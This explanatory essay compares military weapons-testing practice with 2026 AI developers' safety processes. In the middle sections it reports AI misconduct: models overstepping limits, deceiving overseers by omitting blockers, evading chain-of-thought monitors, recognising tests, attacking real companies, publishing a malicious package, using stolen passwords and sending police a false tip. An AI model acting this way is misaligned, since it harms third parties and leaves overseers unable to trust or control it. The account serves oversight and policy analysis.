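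In AI, red-teaming means probing a model for harmful or unwanted outputs. Much of it consists of trying jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company used its own staff, outsiders and automated attackers to red-team Astra. The company also reran jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models, much as defense engineers repeat old tests after a software change.

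Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see if they would overstep their limits. OpenAI reported at the launch that, without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

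A score of zero on a test built from a known accident shows that the developer fixed that fault. It is weaker evidence about the next fault, and two findings weaken it further. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated, according to system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than in actual use. Defense testers have never had to allow for this, because a missile battery cannot recognize a test.

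OpenAI has outsiders test its most capable models. In November it started letting four organizations work inside the company, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes their access as much less than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

### Sign-off, publication and what follows

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is no more precise than the Pentagon's definition of acceptable risk. But a weapon's future users must also agree to its more serious risks, while OpenAI's framework gives nobody outside the company a comparable say.

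OpenAI can also change the framework itself. In August, it was preparing another version while tightening its controls, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 System Card (2026) on November 17, the day the model launched. The card describes the evaluations behind each rating, the threats the safeguards are meant to stop and the results of the alignment tests, and it has a change log for later corrections. This is far more than the public usually sees about a weapon, but it is the developer's own account, and readers have little means of checking it.

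Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which list results and argue for a conclusion. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), described the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by other employees and one by METR. Anthropic redacts parts of such reports, but in April 2026 it said it would show some outside reviewers the redacted text and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

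OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, and it still stages some releases, though now over days. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organizations in a program for cyber defenders, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which also has a Critical rating, reached subscribers and developers on the same day, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). OpenAI still limits the strongest cyber abilities to vetted users.

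After release, smaller programs called classifiers sort requests and answers and block some dangerous uses as they happen. AI agents and human staff also search past use for signs of cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and misbehavior by the model. OpenAI extended the monitoring for model misbehavior to all outside use in which GPT-6 Astra operates tools. If the company finds a problem, it can change the classifiers or a product's standing instructions without retraining the model. It can also replace the model, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. An Army program would need a new hazard review for a change that large. OpenAI's equivalent is to rerun its own evaluations and publish a new card.

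### One model shelved, the next released

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI did release a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and Willison lists its price in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026).

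GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI released it anyway, added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions, and reported the problem in the system card under the heading "Blocker Deception".

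The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can have consequences. OpenAI gave up a planned flagship release while, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both it and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings. But the news came out during the September pause, two months after the Hugging Face break-in became public, when releasing a model known to overstep its limits would have been unusually embarrassing. This one decision doesn't show what the company would do under less scrutiny.

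OpenAI publishes system cards for models it releases, so outsiders can read at length about the omissions it judged tolerable in GPT-6.2 but know much less about the behavior it judged intolerable in GPT-6.1. They would need details of both to work out what behavior the company accepts in a model it releases.

### Safety cases for training runs

On September 28, eight days after the DNS escape, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents would ideally be safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this "an aspirational north star" and said it was still writing the framework. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating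 practices and the investigation of misbehavior.

OpenAI's version of a safety case covers a training run on the company's own computers, before the model has any customers, whereas a British safety case covers a system in use. The argument for a training run is easier to write because the developer can describe the setting exactly and test a claim such as "the model cannot reach the internet", though a careful reader might have doubted that claim because of the DNS settings. A released model is much harder to cover because people will use it in ways that nobody has listed.

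The Nimrod's safety case failed partly because almost nobody read it critically. At OpenAI, an internal safety group may check the decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them. So the reviewers with the most time to read a safety case are likely to be colleagues of the people who wrote it.

### Anthropic's accident reports

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by July 24 had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. It explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had been playing capture the flag, an exercise in which a hacker must find a hidden piece of data on a target machine. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access,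 but the test environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, was connected to the internet, and neither company had noticed.

In one case, the made-up target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install software from. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose passwords the model then used. In the last case, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations by July 30, and neither had detected anything.

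Anthropic assumed that its partner had sealed the test environment, much as the Army had assumed before the Dhahran failure that no crew would run a Patriot for 20 hours. A short check of the actual setting would have exposed either mistake.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its investigators had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed.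 Its pre-release audits had given no warning of behavior this serious.

The September report also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the July search had missed. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, compared with 141,006 test runs in the July search, and found nothing else as serious.

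On September 28, Anthropic found another mishap in its test logs. The company had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to carry out sample tasks on random web pages, and on July 18 the model sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness account of a real unsolved murder, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The tip went to spam. Anthropic acknowledged in an October 9 report that the instructions had forbidden the model to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out submitting forms.

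Detection took about seven months for the January incident, about three months for the earliest of the July cases and 72 days for the police tip. OpenAI's monitors took 15 minutes to detect an incident in September, but they were checking for internet access from a network that should have had none. Anthropic's police tip came from a test in which the model was supposed to be online, so internet access did not indicate a problem.

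Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the test and alerts a person. Anthropic now requires outside testers who use models without cyber safeguards to commit to verifying that the test environment is isolated before every test, checking that the task is solvable, and stating which targets are off limits. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. In October it cut live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026).

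Some of these fixes have already shown limits. When Anthropic tested newer models in a copy of the PyPI scenario, they took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. They did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. This was true in the test, so the figure may not predict what they would do on the real internet. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the events as simulated. The software that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior.

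As accident investigations, these reports are detailed and often unflattering, and the September report publicly corrects the previous one. The Nimrod and Patriot investigators worked for governments, whereas Anthropic chose to open its inquiry and negotiated METR's access by contract, at first for eight weeks. OpenAI likewise worked with the security firm CrowdStrike on the Hugging Face break-in, while METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their own findings. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose publishing an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

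### Eight habits compared

| Habit | Defense practice | Company practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed requirements | The customer writes testable requirements for a stated use. | The company writes its own capability thresholds and alignment standards, and can revise them. |
| Hazard analysis | The program team rates the severity and probability of each hazard in the whole system. | OpenAI analyzes threats in three tracked categories and rates each model's capabilities. |
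| Independent check | High-stakes programs may pay a separate body to verify and validate. The operational test office approves test plans for major weapons. | Outside groups test the most capable models on terms agreed with the company. |
| Realistic-use test | Typical users run the system in realistic conditions. | Staff use the model for real work, and OpenAI replays past coding tasks. |
| Authority to stop | Officials can refuse to accept a risk. The law bars full production of a major weapon before its operational test is complete. | Company leadership approves or rejects safeguards, with board oversight. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. |
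| Control of changes | Programs review hazards again when the software, hardware, users or mission change. | OpenAI reruns known jailbreaks and publishes new system cards. Anthropic re-certifies training tasks that it has repaired. |
| Accident investigation | Government-appointed investigators or auditors have examined major accidents. | The company investigates, sometimes with outside groups, and decides what to disclose. |
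| Published evidence | Operational test reports on major weapons go to Congress. Hazard logs go to the government. | System cards go to the public. Anthropic also publishes risk reports with redactions. |

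## Four views of what was lost

Companies release frontier models on terms that weapons suppliers don't get. This is a loss only if AI developers once followed defense assurance practices and those practices would help with today's models. Khlaaf and Myers West believe that companies discarded safeguards that worked. AI's early history suggests instead that the field never had them. Many developers think they have found methods that suit their models better, and the Pentagon's current leaders want military testing to move as fast as the companies do.

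### Companies discarded working safeguards

Khlaaf and Myers West argued in April 2025 that safety engineers spent decades learning how to judge dangerous machines, and that AI companies then kept the engineers' words but weakened their meanings. The two call this "safety revisionism" and worry about its effect on the officials who approve military systems. An official who reads that a model has a "safety case" may assume that the supplier has done the work the term stands for in defense.

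Their first example is the word "safety," which to an engineer means keeping a system from harming people, the environment or valuable equipment. AI companies often use it to mean either alignment or keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. A system can do well on both and still be unsafe in the engineer's sense. Even if the air-defense software described earlier had no purpose except defending the base, and its crew was loyal and well trained, it could still label a friendly jet as a missile.

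Khlaaf and Myers West think the new meaning also made safety easier to dismiss. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things, including "reliable power plants". They reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering.

The meaning of "red-teaming" changed in a similar way. In security, a red team stages an attack on an organization to see whether its staff notice and respond, whereas AI developers probe a model for harmful outputs and adjust its safeguards. The closest technique in test engineering is stress testing, which feeds a system extreme or unusual inputs to find unknown failures. But a stress test checks a stated requirement in a stated setting. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that without a stated requirement and setting, a red team can collect bad outputs but can't show that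 a system is safe enough for a mission. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the safeguards developed through red-teaming.

Their most technical objection concerns Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which included "safety cases with red-team validation" and explained the phrase as "a robustness target set based on a safety case". They say this gets the order backwards. Society should first decide how much risk it will accept, analysts should turn that into a threshold, and the developer should then use a safety case to argue that the system stays within it. If the target comes from the safety case, the developer who writes the case also decides how safe the system has to be. If the supplier of the air-defense software found that it classified 94% of missiles correctly, and then wrote a safety case concluding that 94% was the right requirement, the Army would still not know whether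 to accept the software.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object that DeepMind treated the safety case as a mitigation, a measure that reduces risk. Engineers use a safety case to look for hazards and to show that mitigations, such as a lock on the firing recommendation, deal with them.

Khlaaf and Myers West find other company promises too vague to test, such as a commitment that models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe". The companies gave no probability and did not say what counts as a catastrophe. Industrial engineers, by contrast, let a safety function at the strictest integrity level fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Khlaaf and Myers West also would not accept average human performance as the standard for military AI, because AI systems fail in unpredictable ways that people don't.

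They compare the tests themselves to aircraft certification. The Federal Aviation Administration approves each design against airworthiness requirements for that kind of aircraft. It does not certify vehicles in general, because the requirements and the acceptable risk depend on the vehicle and where people will use it. A general AI benchmark is like a certificate for vehicles in general. A high score on puzzles is little reason to trust a model to select targets, because nobody has tested it against the requirements of that job. When the AI Now Institute released the paper, Khlaaf said that "vague claims of capabilities" were replacing "tried-and-true evaluation approaches".

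### What Chauncey Starr thought about risk

The argument about who should set the threshold comes from Starr, the nuclear engineer who proposed a limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Starr distinguished two ways of valuing harm. Suppose one accident disables one person for a year, and another disables 365 people for a day each. A planner who only adds up the lost days will rate them equally bad. Someone who thinks each further day of disability is harder on the victim than the last will rate the first as worse.

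Starr thought that autocracies and military organizations lean toward adding up, while democracies use a mix of both methods. Engineers can estimate how many people an accident would disable and for how long, but those estimates can't determine which mix a society should use, so he wanted technologists only to measure risk. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that a company that sets its own threshold for AI is making a political decision, which includes how many deaths to accept.

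In a 1970 letter to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, Starr, then dean of engineering at UCLA, said he had not tried to establish or advocate any social standard. His 1969 paper in *Science* had only described the balance between risk and benefit that society had already struck. By 1981, however, he was recommending numbers for nuclear plants, including a design target of one death a year per 100 million people in addition to the upper limit. The target is 10,000 times stricter than the limit, which leaves much room for argument between them. Recommending a number is different from imposing one, but the two roles that Khlaaf and Myers West want to keep apart can be hard to separate in practice.

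Starr also pointed out in the letter that protecting a large investment can often require more safety than the public demands. A utility loses its reactor in a meltdown, so it has its own reasons to be careful. This reasoning applies less well to AI, because a company whose model causes an accident may lose customers or face lawsuits, but it still has the model and can patch it and keep selling it. If Starr was right about reactors, private money is not necessarily bad for safety, and much depends on whether an accident destroys something the owner paid for.

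Khlaaf and Myers West want new bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and courts to set thresholds for AI. They admit this could take years or decades. Until then, they would hold military AI to existing military standards.

The most direct objection to this view is that its main precedent is nuclear power, which can't show that AI developers ever had these safeguards. The military standards are also less fixed than this view implies, since the Pentagon's system safety standard lets an official with the appropriate authority accept even a High risk.

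### There was little to lose

One view, inferred from the historical record, is that AI research was never subject to these rules, whoever paid for it. The military was paying for software such as the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems and was not meant for combat. A wrong proof would not have injured anyone, so a hazard analysis would have served no purpose. ARPA also deliberately avoided monitoring its researchers closely.

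On this view, the strict rules depended on the product rather than on who funded it. The Pentagon applies them to equipment it intends to use, and its system safety standard binds a supplier only if the contract requires it. Comparing a Patriot battery with a chatbot therefore confuses a difference in products with a difference in funding.

A fairer comparison is between one AI laboratory and another. In the 1960s, two people at ARPA could approve a project with few specific objectives. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026, it published a long account of its tests and let outsiders examine the model. It had also recently shelved a model that fell short of its standards. By that comparison, AI developers now provide more evidence about safety than they did when the military funded them, though their systems can also do far more damage.

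AI systems can also fairly be compared with other commercial software. Companies have long sold programs with known faults and fixed them later. A frontier developer that releases a model and patches it the next week may be following the habits of its own industry, with some extra testing for unusual dangers. If so, calling those habits a weakened version of weapons testing would be misleading.

Military software wasn't a model of good practice either, according to the Pentagon's own advisers. In *Software Is Never Done*, McQuade, Murray and colleagues (2019) wrote that a 1987 study of military software by another advisory board "pretty much said it all", and their report includes a review of 37 years of earlier studies. They complained mainly that the software arrived late and cost too much, not that it was dangerous. But they also called much of it brittle, and they wouldn't have recommended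 restoring the old system.

Someone can accept all of this and still want strict rules for AI, but they would have to argue for those rules as something new, and they would have less reason to copy a standard written for missiles.

One rebuttal is that most early AI never came close enough to use for the rules to matter. If the Army had wanted to put a 1970 laboratory program into a weapon, it could have demanded requirements and an acceptance test first. A company can now release a research model to the public after passing only its own tests. AI may have lost the long gap between research and use, which gave someone other than the developer an occasion to check the system.

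### Better-fitting methods replaced the old ones

Developers' frontier safety frameworks rest on the idea that a general-purpose model needs a different kind of test, and some governments have acted on the same idea. Khlaaf and Myers West, who think the idea is mistaken, count the UK's AI Security Institute among the bodies that rely on capability evaluations.

A system's requirements depend on what it is for. The Army knows what its air-defense software is for, but a frontier model may both write code and summarize contracts, and its users will find uses for it that its developer never considered. A developer who tested it against a list of known uses would learn little about the others, and the list would soon be out of date.

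Frontier developers therefore begin with a few very bad outcomes, such as a biological attack, and identify the abilities a model would need to contribute to one. If capable testers try hard to draw out those abilities and fail, the model probably can't contribute much to that outcome in any use, including unforeseen ones. An ordinary specification couldn't support a conclusion about all uses.

If the model has the ability, the company adds safeguards and may release it in stages. A small group of users then encounters the remaining problems first, while the company can still withdraw the model without much disruption. For a similar reason, the Pentagon limits a major weapon to small batches until an operational test is complete.

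The older methods also did little to address misuse. The Pentagon's hazard analysis mainly covers accidents caused by malfunctions or operator error. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital network may be working perfectly. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its Critical rating because of what the model could do when it worked, so a search for malfunctions would not have led to that rating.

Developers have not rejected the older methods entirely. OpenAI hopes to have safety cases for training runs, where the developer can describe the setting in advance. That fits the claim that the choice of method should depend on how fully anyone can specify the setting.

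The argument depends on testers finding the capabilities a model has. If they miss one because they lacked time or because the model recognized the test, they have learned much less than they think. Capability evaluations also don't measure reliability. A model that can't help a terrorist could still get a child's drug dose wrong.

Khlaaf and Myers West accept that developers can improve capability evaluations by borrowing from safety engineering. But they reply that safety always depends on the setting, which an organization deploying a model in a command post knows. That organization can write requirements for its system even if nobody can write them for the model. Khlaaf had tried something similar in 2022, when she and four co-authors published a framework for analyzing the hazards of language models that write code.

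Few researchers are testing language models for military use, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its paper *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counts 54 studies of language-model benchmarks in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025, of which only about 2% concerned defense. Most of the defense studies dealt with cyberattacks and biosecurity, the same dangers that companies track in their frameworks. An officer who wants to know whether a model can plan a supply route will learn little from a test of whether it can design a pathogen. The count came from a simple search of one repository, so it leaves out classified tests and probably some public ones.

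### Defense should test at commercial speed

The Pentagon's advisers have argued for years that its software testing should change. In a 2019 study for the Defense Department, which Congress had ordered, McQuade and colleagues concluded that speed and cycle time, the time from one version to the next, are the most important measures for managing software. They consider delay itself a danger, because soldiers waiting for better software have to fight with what they have.

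The corrected clock software for the Patriot system that failed at Dhahran arrived a day after the attack. More testing before the war might have found the fault, but once the Army had found it, the soldiers needed a faster way to get the correction. A company that can update millions of phones overnight has solved this delivery problem.

McQuade and colleagues blame the delays partly on rules written for hardware. Engineers can design, test, build and maintain a tank in sequence, but software needs continuous improvement, and a test result describes only the version tested. The pace of AI makes this more pressing. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra after 75 days. At that pace, it would replace its model 58 times in the roughly 12 years that major defense programs expect to take to deliver a first working capability. The comparison is loose, since many of those programs involve ships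 or aircraft, but a program that chose its model at the start would deliver one that was long out of date.

The Defense Innovation Board's *Ten Commandments of Software* (2019), an appendix to the study, sets the goal of deploying software at least as fast as adversaries can change their tactics. But it also warns that software ranges from office products to specialized programs inside weapons, and that each type needs its own tools and methods.

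In a January memo setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth went further, writing that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He wants the latest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

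Hegseth named "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Congress wrote the operational test for major weapons into law, so the board can't waive it. But the rules on which official may accept which level of risk come from a Pentagon instruction, and the board could in principle waive many of them.

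The strategy does include a kind of testing. Hegseth wants "continuous field experimentation", in which operators use AI systems and report problems within days, and suppliers then send out improvements. The strongest version of the argument is that realistic use is the best test available, as defense testers have always said, and that the Pentagon should start it early and never stop.

Hegseth had already given similar reasons for shrinking the operational test office. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. He ordered the office cut to 30 civilian and 15 military positions, which he said would save more than $300 million a year. He did not say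 which functions were redundant or which weapons they had delayed, so the memo shows why he made the cuts but doesn't establish that the problem existed.

In their 2019 study, McQuade and colleagues wanted the military to build shared infrastructure for rapid deployment and testing together, with security work throughout the life of the software. Hegseth's 2026 strategy instead lists testing as an obstacle.

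Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the military adopts technology rather than by how well the technology works. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact", but the monthly reports on his seven leading projects are to focus on deployment speed. CSIS argues that speed without suitable tests could produce a force that "simply makes bad decisions faster". It proposes trials in which staff do the same task with and without AI, to see whether the AI helps. Such trials take time, though probably far less than a traditional weapons test.

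### The questions that divide them

The four views differ partly on values. Evidence can't settle how much danger a society should accept for the sake of speed, or whether a company's leaders are the right people to decide. But the views also differ on factual questions.

Khlaaf and Myers West have a much stronger case if military-funded AI met military testing standards, at least when the military planned to use it. Good evidence would be an AI system with written requirements and a test it could have failed. The best evidence would be a system that failed its test and stayed out of service. A theorem-proving program that nobody tested for safety is weak evidence either way, because nobody planned to field it.

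Khlaaf and Myers West disagree with the developers most directly about whether the older methods work on general-purpose models. Both sides could be partly right, because engineers might be able to analyze the hazards of a medical or military system built around a model without being able to say anything useful about the model as a whole. In that case, the older methods would not work on the models developers sell, but a hospital or an army would still be right to demand a hazard analysis of the system before using it.

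The case for capability evaluations depends heavily on who checks the developer and whether they can stop a release. A company has a commercial reason not to search too thoroughly for dangerous abilities. An outsider with enough access and the power to block a release could partly fill the role that a demanding military customer plays for a weapon. If no outsider has both, the complaint about companies setting their own thresholds still applies, even if their tests are technically better than the old ones.

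Renewed military buying could also revive the older assurance norms. If funders shape those norms, the Pentagon can be expected to demand more of AI suppliers than the public can. Whether it does depends on what the law and the contracts require, and on whether officials enforce a requirement that would delay a model they want. Hegseth's strategy suggests that a military customer may use its power to demand speed instead of evidence.

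The claim that speed protects soldiers can also be tested. It holds if frequent updates remove faults faster than they introduce them, and if soldiers can find the remaining faults without getting hurt. To find out, the Pentagon would have to keep good records of how its AI systems fail in use, and someone would need time to read them.

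## Did military-funded AI ever meet military testing standards?

Four of the Pentagon's best-known AI projects from the 1980s and early 1990s had written goals and were tested, and military staff used two of them in real operations. But the published accounts give no sign that any of the four had what the Pentagon expects of a major weapon: requirements fixed in advance, an independent operational test, and a formal decision to accept the remaining risk. Military sponsors did create a lasting norm for AI through research competitions, in which an outside body scored every team's system on data the team had never seen.

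### The vehicle and the cockpit assistant

DARPA judged the self-driving Army vehicle in its ten-year Strategic Computing program by demonstrations with set distances and speeds. In May 1985, the vehicle followed the center line of a road for about 1,000 meters in about 1,000 seconds, a walking pace. Some 80 military and academic officials watched, according to Lockheed Martin, whose predecessor Martin Marietta built the vehicle. Six months later, the vehicle drove a course at up to 10 kilometers an hour and turned around at a junction. By 1986, it was reaching 20 kilometers an hour on a longer track with some obstacles.

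The Autonomous Land Vehicle passed these tests, but they were weaker evidence of its abilities than they seemed. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, which draws on Roland and Shiman's history, small changes in light or shadow changed the vehicle's behavior from one day to the next. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot. Martin Marietta could spend six months preparing for a demonstration, and Takeo Kanade, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told DARPA in late 1987 that the project was "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and canceled the project the following April.

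The vehicle did what DARPA had specified, so it had passed a kind of verification. But nobody could validate it, because the Army had no use in mind for a robotic vehicle. One officer complained that it was huge, slow and white, and would make an easy target.

The Air Force did want its cockpit assistant, the Pilot's Associate. It combined five expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The two lead contractors, Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft, offered to pay half the development costs because they hoped to win a fighter contract, so even this military project relied partly on private money. In a simulated cockpit in March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it took 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight. The Air Force hoped to have a version ready for aircraft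 within three years.

Lockheed's team tested the Pilot's Associate as well as demonstrating it. *Verification and validation testing of the Pilot's Associate* (Geddes, 1991) describes combat simulations, tests of separate software units, real-time performance tests and an evaluation with people operating the system. This was a serious test program, though the developer's own team ran it. In the same year, the Air Force's program manager and chief engineer wrote that verification and validation of such systems was an area "lacking techniques".

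The Pilot's Associate never entered service, but not because it failed an acceptance test. The engineers could see for themselves that the software could not recognize certain maneuvers or predict where the aircraft would end up after them. The program is still the best case for the view that the military held AI to a real standard.

Both ideas took more than 35 years to come close to use in combat units. In January 2026, DARPA confirmed that software from RACER, its off-road driving program, was ready to move to military units after demonstrations with the Army, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that in late 2025, AI aboard an experimental jet with test pilots in the cockpit evaded a simulated missile.

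### Two systems that military staff used

Strategic Computing's battle management system for the Navy came closer to an operational test. In 1986, developers finished a test site near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The software received the same live data as the headquarters, but the developers isolated it so that a mistake could not affect real ships. Experienced officers tried it and told the developers what to fix. By 1987, it could do in 90 minutes some work that had taken 15 hours, and the Navy was using the first of the software's five expert systems to monitor ships. The other four stayed in testing until they were ready.

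This arrangement had typical users, realistic conditions and little danger, which are among the most valuable features of an operational test. However, Good Science Project mentions no independent tester and no score the system had to reach. The Navy sent a related system on a six-month voyage even though the system could not yet keep up with events in real time.

DART, a program for planning the movement of troops and equipment, went from idea to wartime use in months. DARPA had conceived it as a test bed for new planning methods. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the U.S. Transportation Command needed better tools, because changing a plan on its existing systems often took longer than the crisis the plan was for. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, list the project's documents, and the dates show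 how fast it moved:

| Document | Date |
|---|---|
| Concept of operations, describing how planners would use it | October 30, 1990 |
| Functional specification | November 10, 1990 |
| Test plan | November 16, 1990 |
| Test report | November 16, 1990 |
| User's manual | November 16, 1990 |

Planners in the United States and Europe used DART that winter. The test plan and the test report have the same date, so probably nobody outside the project reviewed the plan before testing began, although the developers may have written it earlier and dated it on delivery. The testers worked for SRA, a contractor that reported to the main developer, BBN. SRA also helped write the functional description, which came out in December 1992, two years after DART went into use. The entry under "Risk Analysis Studies" in that description is "None".

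DART controlled no weapon, and planners could check its results, so it did not need as much scrutiny as an air-defense battery. But a bad transport plan could still have left troops without ammunition, a risk that a hazard analysis would have considered. Testing continued after the war began. Users filed incident reports from February 1991, and SRA reported on four later versions by May 1992. DART's developers released it early, collected complaints and shipped improvements, much as a commercial software company would.

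### NASA's attempts to verify AI

Engineers at NASA, a civilian agency, put more effort into finding out whether AI could pass the checks required for flight software. In the late 1980s, Johnson wrote in *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems* that no credible method existed for validating an expert system on which lives depended. Developers often discovered what the system should do while building it, so testers had no specification to compare it with. The same input could also produce very different answers depending on the order in which the program applied its rules.

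Johnson proposed two sets of requirements. One would describe how well the system should perform, and could stay vague at first. The other would state what the system must and must not do to be safe, and had to be precise enough to check rigorously. An engineer could then try to show that a cockpit assistant would never recommend flying into the ground, even if the engineer couldn't define good tactical advice.

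Most developers worked far less formally. In *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert surveyed 70 people, nearly all developers, about expert systems, mostly in aerospace. They found that 52% of the systems had no documented requirements. Some projects described their system as a prototype even though it had many users. By the respondents' own estimates, three quarters of the systems were less accurate than expected, yet 96% of respondents with an opinion considered their system at least as reliable as ordinary software.

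The researchers examined 50 verification and validation requirements for a planned space station. They judged 16 unusually difficult or impossible for expert systems to meet, often because the requirement assumed a detailed specification. The other 34 could apply much as they did to ordinary software. AI developers of the time could therefore have followed most of the normal rules, but many had not written down what their systems were for.

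Neural networks, which learn from examples, raised a further problem. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, wrote guidelines mainly for networks that stop learning before takeoff. They recommended that engineers check that the network's weights, the numbers it has learned, do not change when it is loaded into the aircraft. Engineers should then run the network on test data and record both its largest error and its average error. These steps are not enough for a network that keeps learning in flight, because its weights change after testing. NASA was still looking for methods to verify such networks.

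NASA flew neural networks in a modified F-15 fighter by limiting the damage they could do. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes a network that helped the pilot control the aircraft after a simulated failure, such as a jammed tail surface. If the aircraft left a set range of conditions, such as altitudes of 15,000 to 35,000 feet, the system switched back to the conventional flight controls. Other software limited the effect of any wrong command from the network. Engineers ran the same test case on the original model, the translated computer code and the flight hardware to check that the results matched within a small tolerance.

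The testers were also somewhat independent of the developers. *F-15 IFCS* (Bosworth) lists NASA's Dryden center as responsible for the flight tests, while Boeing and a research institute wrote the software. The project is good evidence that engineers can make a system safe enough for a supervised experiment without fully verifying the AI inside it. Certification for routine use requires much more, and *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) still offered only partial solutions for certifying systems that learn.

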